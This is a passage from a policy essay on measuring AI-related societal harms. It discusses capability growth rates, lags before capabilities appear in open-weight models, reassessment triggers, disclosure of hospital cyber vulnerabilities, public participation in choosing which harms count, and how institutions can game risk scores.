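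Assessors can still test individual indicators on common, smaller harms, and publish dated predictions that later events could prove wrong. Until they do, a national index is most safely used to sort countries into broad groups. Jang and colleagues' results give little reason to think that a rich country scoring 70 will cope better than one scoring 65.

### Ten times longer tasks by next year

Ledesma and colleagues published their correction more than three years after the pandemic began. People assessing harm from AI will rarely have that long. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person.

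If that pace continues, the number of doublings in *m* months is m / 3.6, and task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6).

| Time that passes | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Securing 40 of country A's hospitals at seven a month | 1.7 | About 3-fold |
| 12 months | From one yearly assessment to the next | 3.3 | About 10-fold |
| 24 months | Age of the data just before the next yearly assessment, if they were a year old to begin with | 6.7 | About 100-fold |

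The last row is plausible, since national statistics are often a year or more old when they are published. The Australian trial, published in 2025, used the 2021 edition of the health index.

A tenfold increase in task length does not mean ten times the damage. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are more relevant to cyberattacks than to biology or emotional dependence. Even for cyberattacks, the added damage depends on how many hospitals have defenses just strong enough to stop attackers at their present skill. Change can also be sudden. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

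New capabilities also spread quickly to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI research writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. Casper and Mindermann put the lag at three to 12 months, depending on the capability. If a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model at a random time between two yearly assessments, a three-month lag means there is a 75% chance that an open-weight model will have it before the next assessment. The chance is 50% with a six-month lag and zero with a 12-month lag.

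An assessor could reassess when something relevant changes instead of waiting for a date.

| What changes | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| A model makes attackers better at a known kind of attack | Read the new success probability from existing data on hospitals' resistance |
| A model makes a new kind of attack possible | Test the affected defence again |
| An open-weight model reaches the same level | Raise the estimated number of attackers, and drop any assumption that a developer can cut them off |
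| A hospital changes its supplier or loses security staff | That hospital |

The first row is cheap only if the ministry has already measured resistance across the whole range of skill.

Signs of harm can also prompt a reassessment. Casper and Mindermann describe a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. Capability tests would not necessarily have revealed this, since people could grow attached to the models without the models gaining a new skill.

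Reassessing only after such events also has weaknesses. The ministry may not hear about a new capability, because the developer may not know about it or may not disclose it. A full reassessment after every doubling would mean more than three a year, which few ministries could manage. Some defences also decay without any event an outsider would notice, as when the last employees who can run a service by hand retire. A yearly check still makes sense for staffing, stockpiles and backups, with quick tests of single defences in between.

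How sensitive the triggers should be is a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. Retesting one defence is cheap and easy to abandon, so a ministry can order a retest on weak evidence and wait for the result before it buys anything.

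### Developers and defenders each have half the data

Gandhi and colleagues note that developers hold the data on capabilities and use, while governments are better placed to collect data on defences. A ministry with excellent records on its hospitals may therefore not learn of a new AI hacking capability until criminals have it.

More than 100 people contributed to the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies and of government safety institutes. It has a section on "downstream impact assessment", the study of how AI affects people and institutions in practice. Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers, call this work the most direct way to study emerging risks but say that current research greatly neglects it. They name three obstacles to using companies' data: the need to protect users' privacy, the lack of infrastructure for sharing findings,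 and the difficulty of inferring harm from usage records. They also recommend shared incident reporting, noting that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool accident data.

The consensus is a research agenda and is not binding. As of early December 2026, no public arrangement seemed to combine developers' data on capabilities and use with institutions' data on their defences. For example, the ledger of Anthropic's Project Glasswing records software flaws but not how many hospitals have installed the fixes.

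Better access to usage data would only partly help, because many people who could be harmed don't use AI. Casper and Mindermann cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. These people do not appear in developers' usage records, but fraudsters using AI can still deceive them, and an AI-assisted attack can close their hospital. Incident reports include such victims, but only after the harm has happened.

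Before a model's release, a government testing institute could combine the developer's model with the ministry's knowledge of its hospitals. The ministry would describe its typical hospitals, including their software and how late they install patches, without naming any. The institute would build copies of their networks on isolated computers and measure how many the new model could break into. The developer would not have to hand over the model's weights, and the ministry would get an estimate of how likely the model is to break into hospitals like its own. The copies would leave out staff, who make mistakes and sometimes notice intruders, so the result would still need checking against real incidents.

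### Publishing the weak points

Suppose the ministry in country A finds that 70 of its 200 hospitals are open to attack and publishes their names. Attackers who chose hospitals at random would succeed in 35% of their 200 attempts a year, at a cost of £70 million. If they attacked only the hospitals on the list, every attempt could succeed, raising the annual cost to £200 million.

Keeping the whole assessment secret also prevents outside researchers from finding its mistakes and patients from pressing for repairs they don't know they need. A minister could claim that the hospitals are safe, and no one would be able to dispute it. Secrecy also protects hospitals less as attackers' tools improve, because a criminal can use an AI agent to scan every hospital's network and find the weak ones without seeing the assessment.

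In computer security, a widely used compromise is for a researcher who finds a flaw to tell the software's maker privately, then publish the details after a repair or a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in common software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, and publication lets others check the finding.

Publishing software flaws after a 90-day deadline works because the maker can usually repair them within weeks. A hospital may need a year to hire security staff and eight years to replace drug pumps that cannot support new encryption. If the ministry set a 90-day deadline, it would publish most of its list long before the hospitals could make the repairs, but without any deadline they would lose the pressure to make them.

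A national risk register can inform the public while telling attackers little about where to strike. The British government keeps a classified assessment of the main risks to the country and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, the public version describes a plausible bad case and gives broad ratings for its likelihood and impact. Readers can argue about whether the government has chosen the right risks and has serious plans for them, but they can't check the ratings against the evidence.

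Country A's ministry could combine the two. It could immediately publish its method and the national figure of 35%, tell each hospital its own result in private, and let auditors with security clearance check a sample. Later it could publish how many of the 70 hospitals had finished their repairs, without naming them. Attackers would learn that about a third of hospitals are weak, which they could discover from a few attempts. The public would have to trust the auditors, so it matters that the ministry cannot choose or dismiss them.

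### Whose harms count

Someone has to decide which harms to assess before anyone can measure them. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts get the most attention, whom the organisers consult and how much risk they will accept. An assessor who consults the public only about the finished scores has already made most of these choices without public input.

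*Troubling taxonomies in GenAI evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) criticises attempts to list every possible effect of generative AI on society. As Gandhi and colleagues summarise the criticism, such lists encourage people to trade off different kinds of harm as if they were separate and could be measured on one scale. They also leave developers to decide which harms to prioritise, a decision that the affected communities need to lead.

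Suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes. One would prevent £10 million of hospital losses, another would keep 50 teenagers from a mental-health crisis caused by a chatbot, and the third would help 2,000 office clerks find new work. An index could rank the three only after someone had decided how much money, illness and lost jobs should each count. That decision also determines who goes without help. If the government protects the hospitals, the clerks bear the cost of losing their jobs, whether or not anyone consulted them.

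Gandhi and colleagues reply that SCAF is neither a taxonomy nor a complete list of impacts, but they take the criticism seriously. They want affected communities to help decide which risks to include and prioritize, and they want the people who run the framework to be accountable to those communities. Their prototype does not yet do this, and its four authors worked at Oxford University, GitHub, Microsoft and Britain's AI Security Institute. They also suggest adding harms closer to everyday life, such as emotional dependence and losing skills through overreliance on AI.

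Participation would not remove the trade-off, because the money would still cover only one programme. People may give too little weight to a disaster that nobody has experienced, and those with the most to lose may have the least time for meetings. Secrecy limits what they can discuss, but patients can say how long their town could manage without a hospital, or whether they would rather pay for backups or more nurses, without knowing which server is unpatched. The assessor could use their answers as the standard for measuring hospitals.

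### Scoring well without becoming safer

Once a score affects money or reputation, the people it covers have a reason to improve it in the easiest way. Ledesma and colleagues note that the Global Health Security Index relies on public information and so can miss abilities a country has not written up. A country could therefore gain points by publishing documents, without any change in what its health workers can do.

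The same could happen in country A. Suppose a hospital gets ten points for a written recovery plan, which costs £5,000, and ten for proving that it can restore its records within two days, which costs £400,000. A manager with a small budget will write the plan. If every hospital does this, the national score rises by ten points even though patients are no safer.

Rewards can also push scores toward greater vulnerability. Rufat and colleagues report that American governments increasingly use social vulnerability indices to set priorities and allocate resources. If aid goes to the places that look most vulnerable, local officials gain by looking worse. They would find it hard to distort census figures on age or income, but they could easily understate their own preparedness on a questionnaire.

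Country A's ministry could award the points for performance in unannounced drills, in which inspectors disconnect a copy of the records system and time the recovery. It would have to vary the drill, or hospitals would prepare only for that one failure. Fining hospitals that fail would take money from those that most need repairs and give their managers a reason to hide the next problem. Paying for the repairs unconditionally would reward neglect, so the ministry could pay in stages, releasing each part only after the hospital passed another drill.
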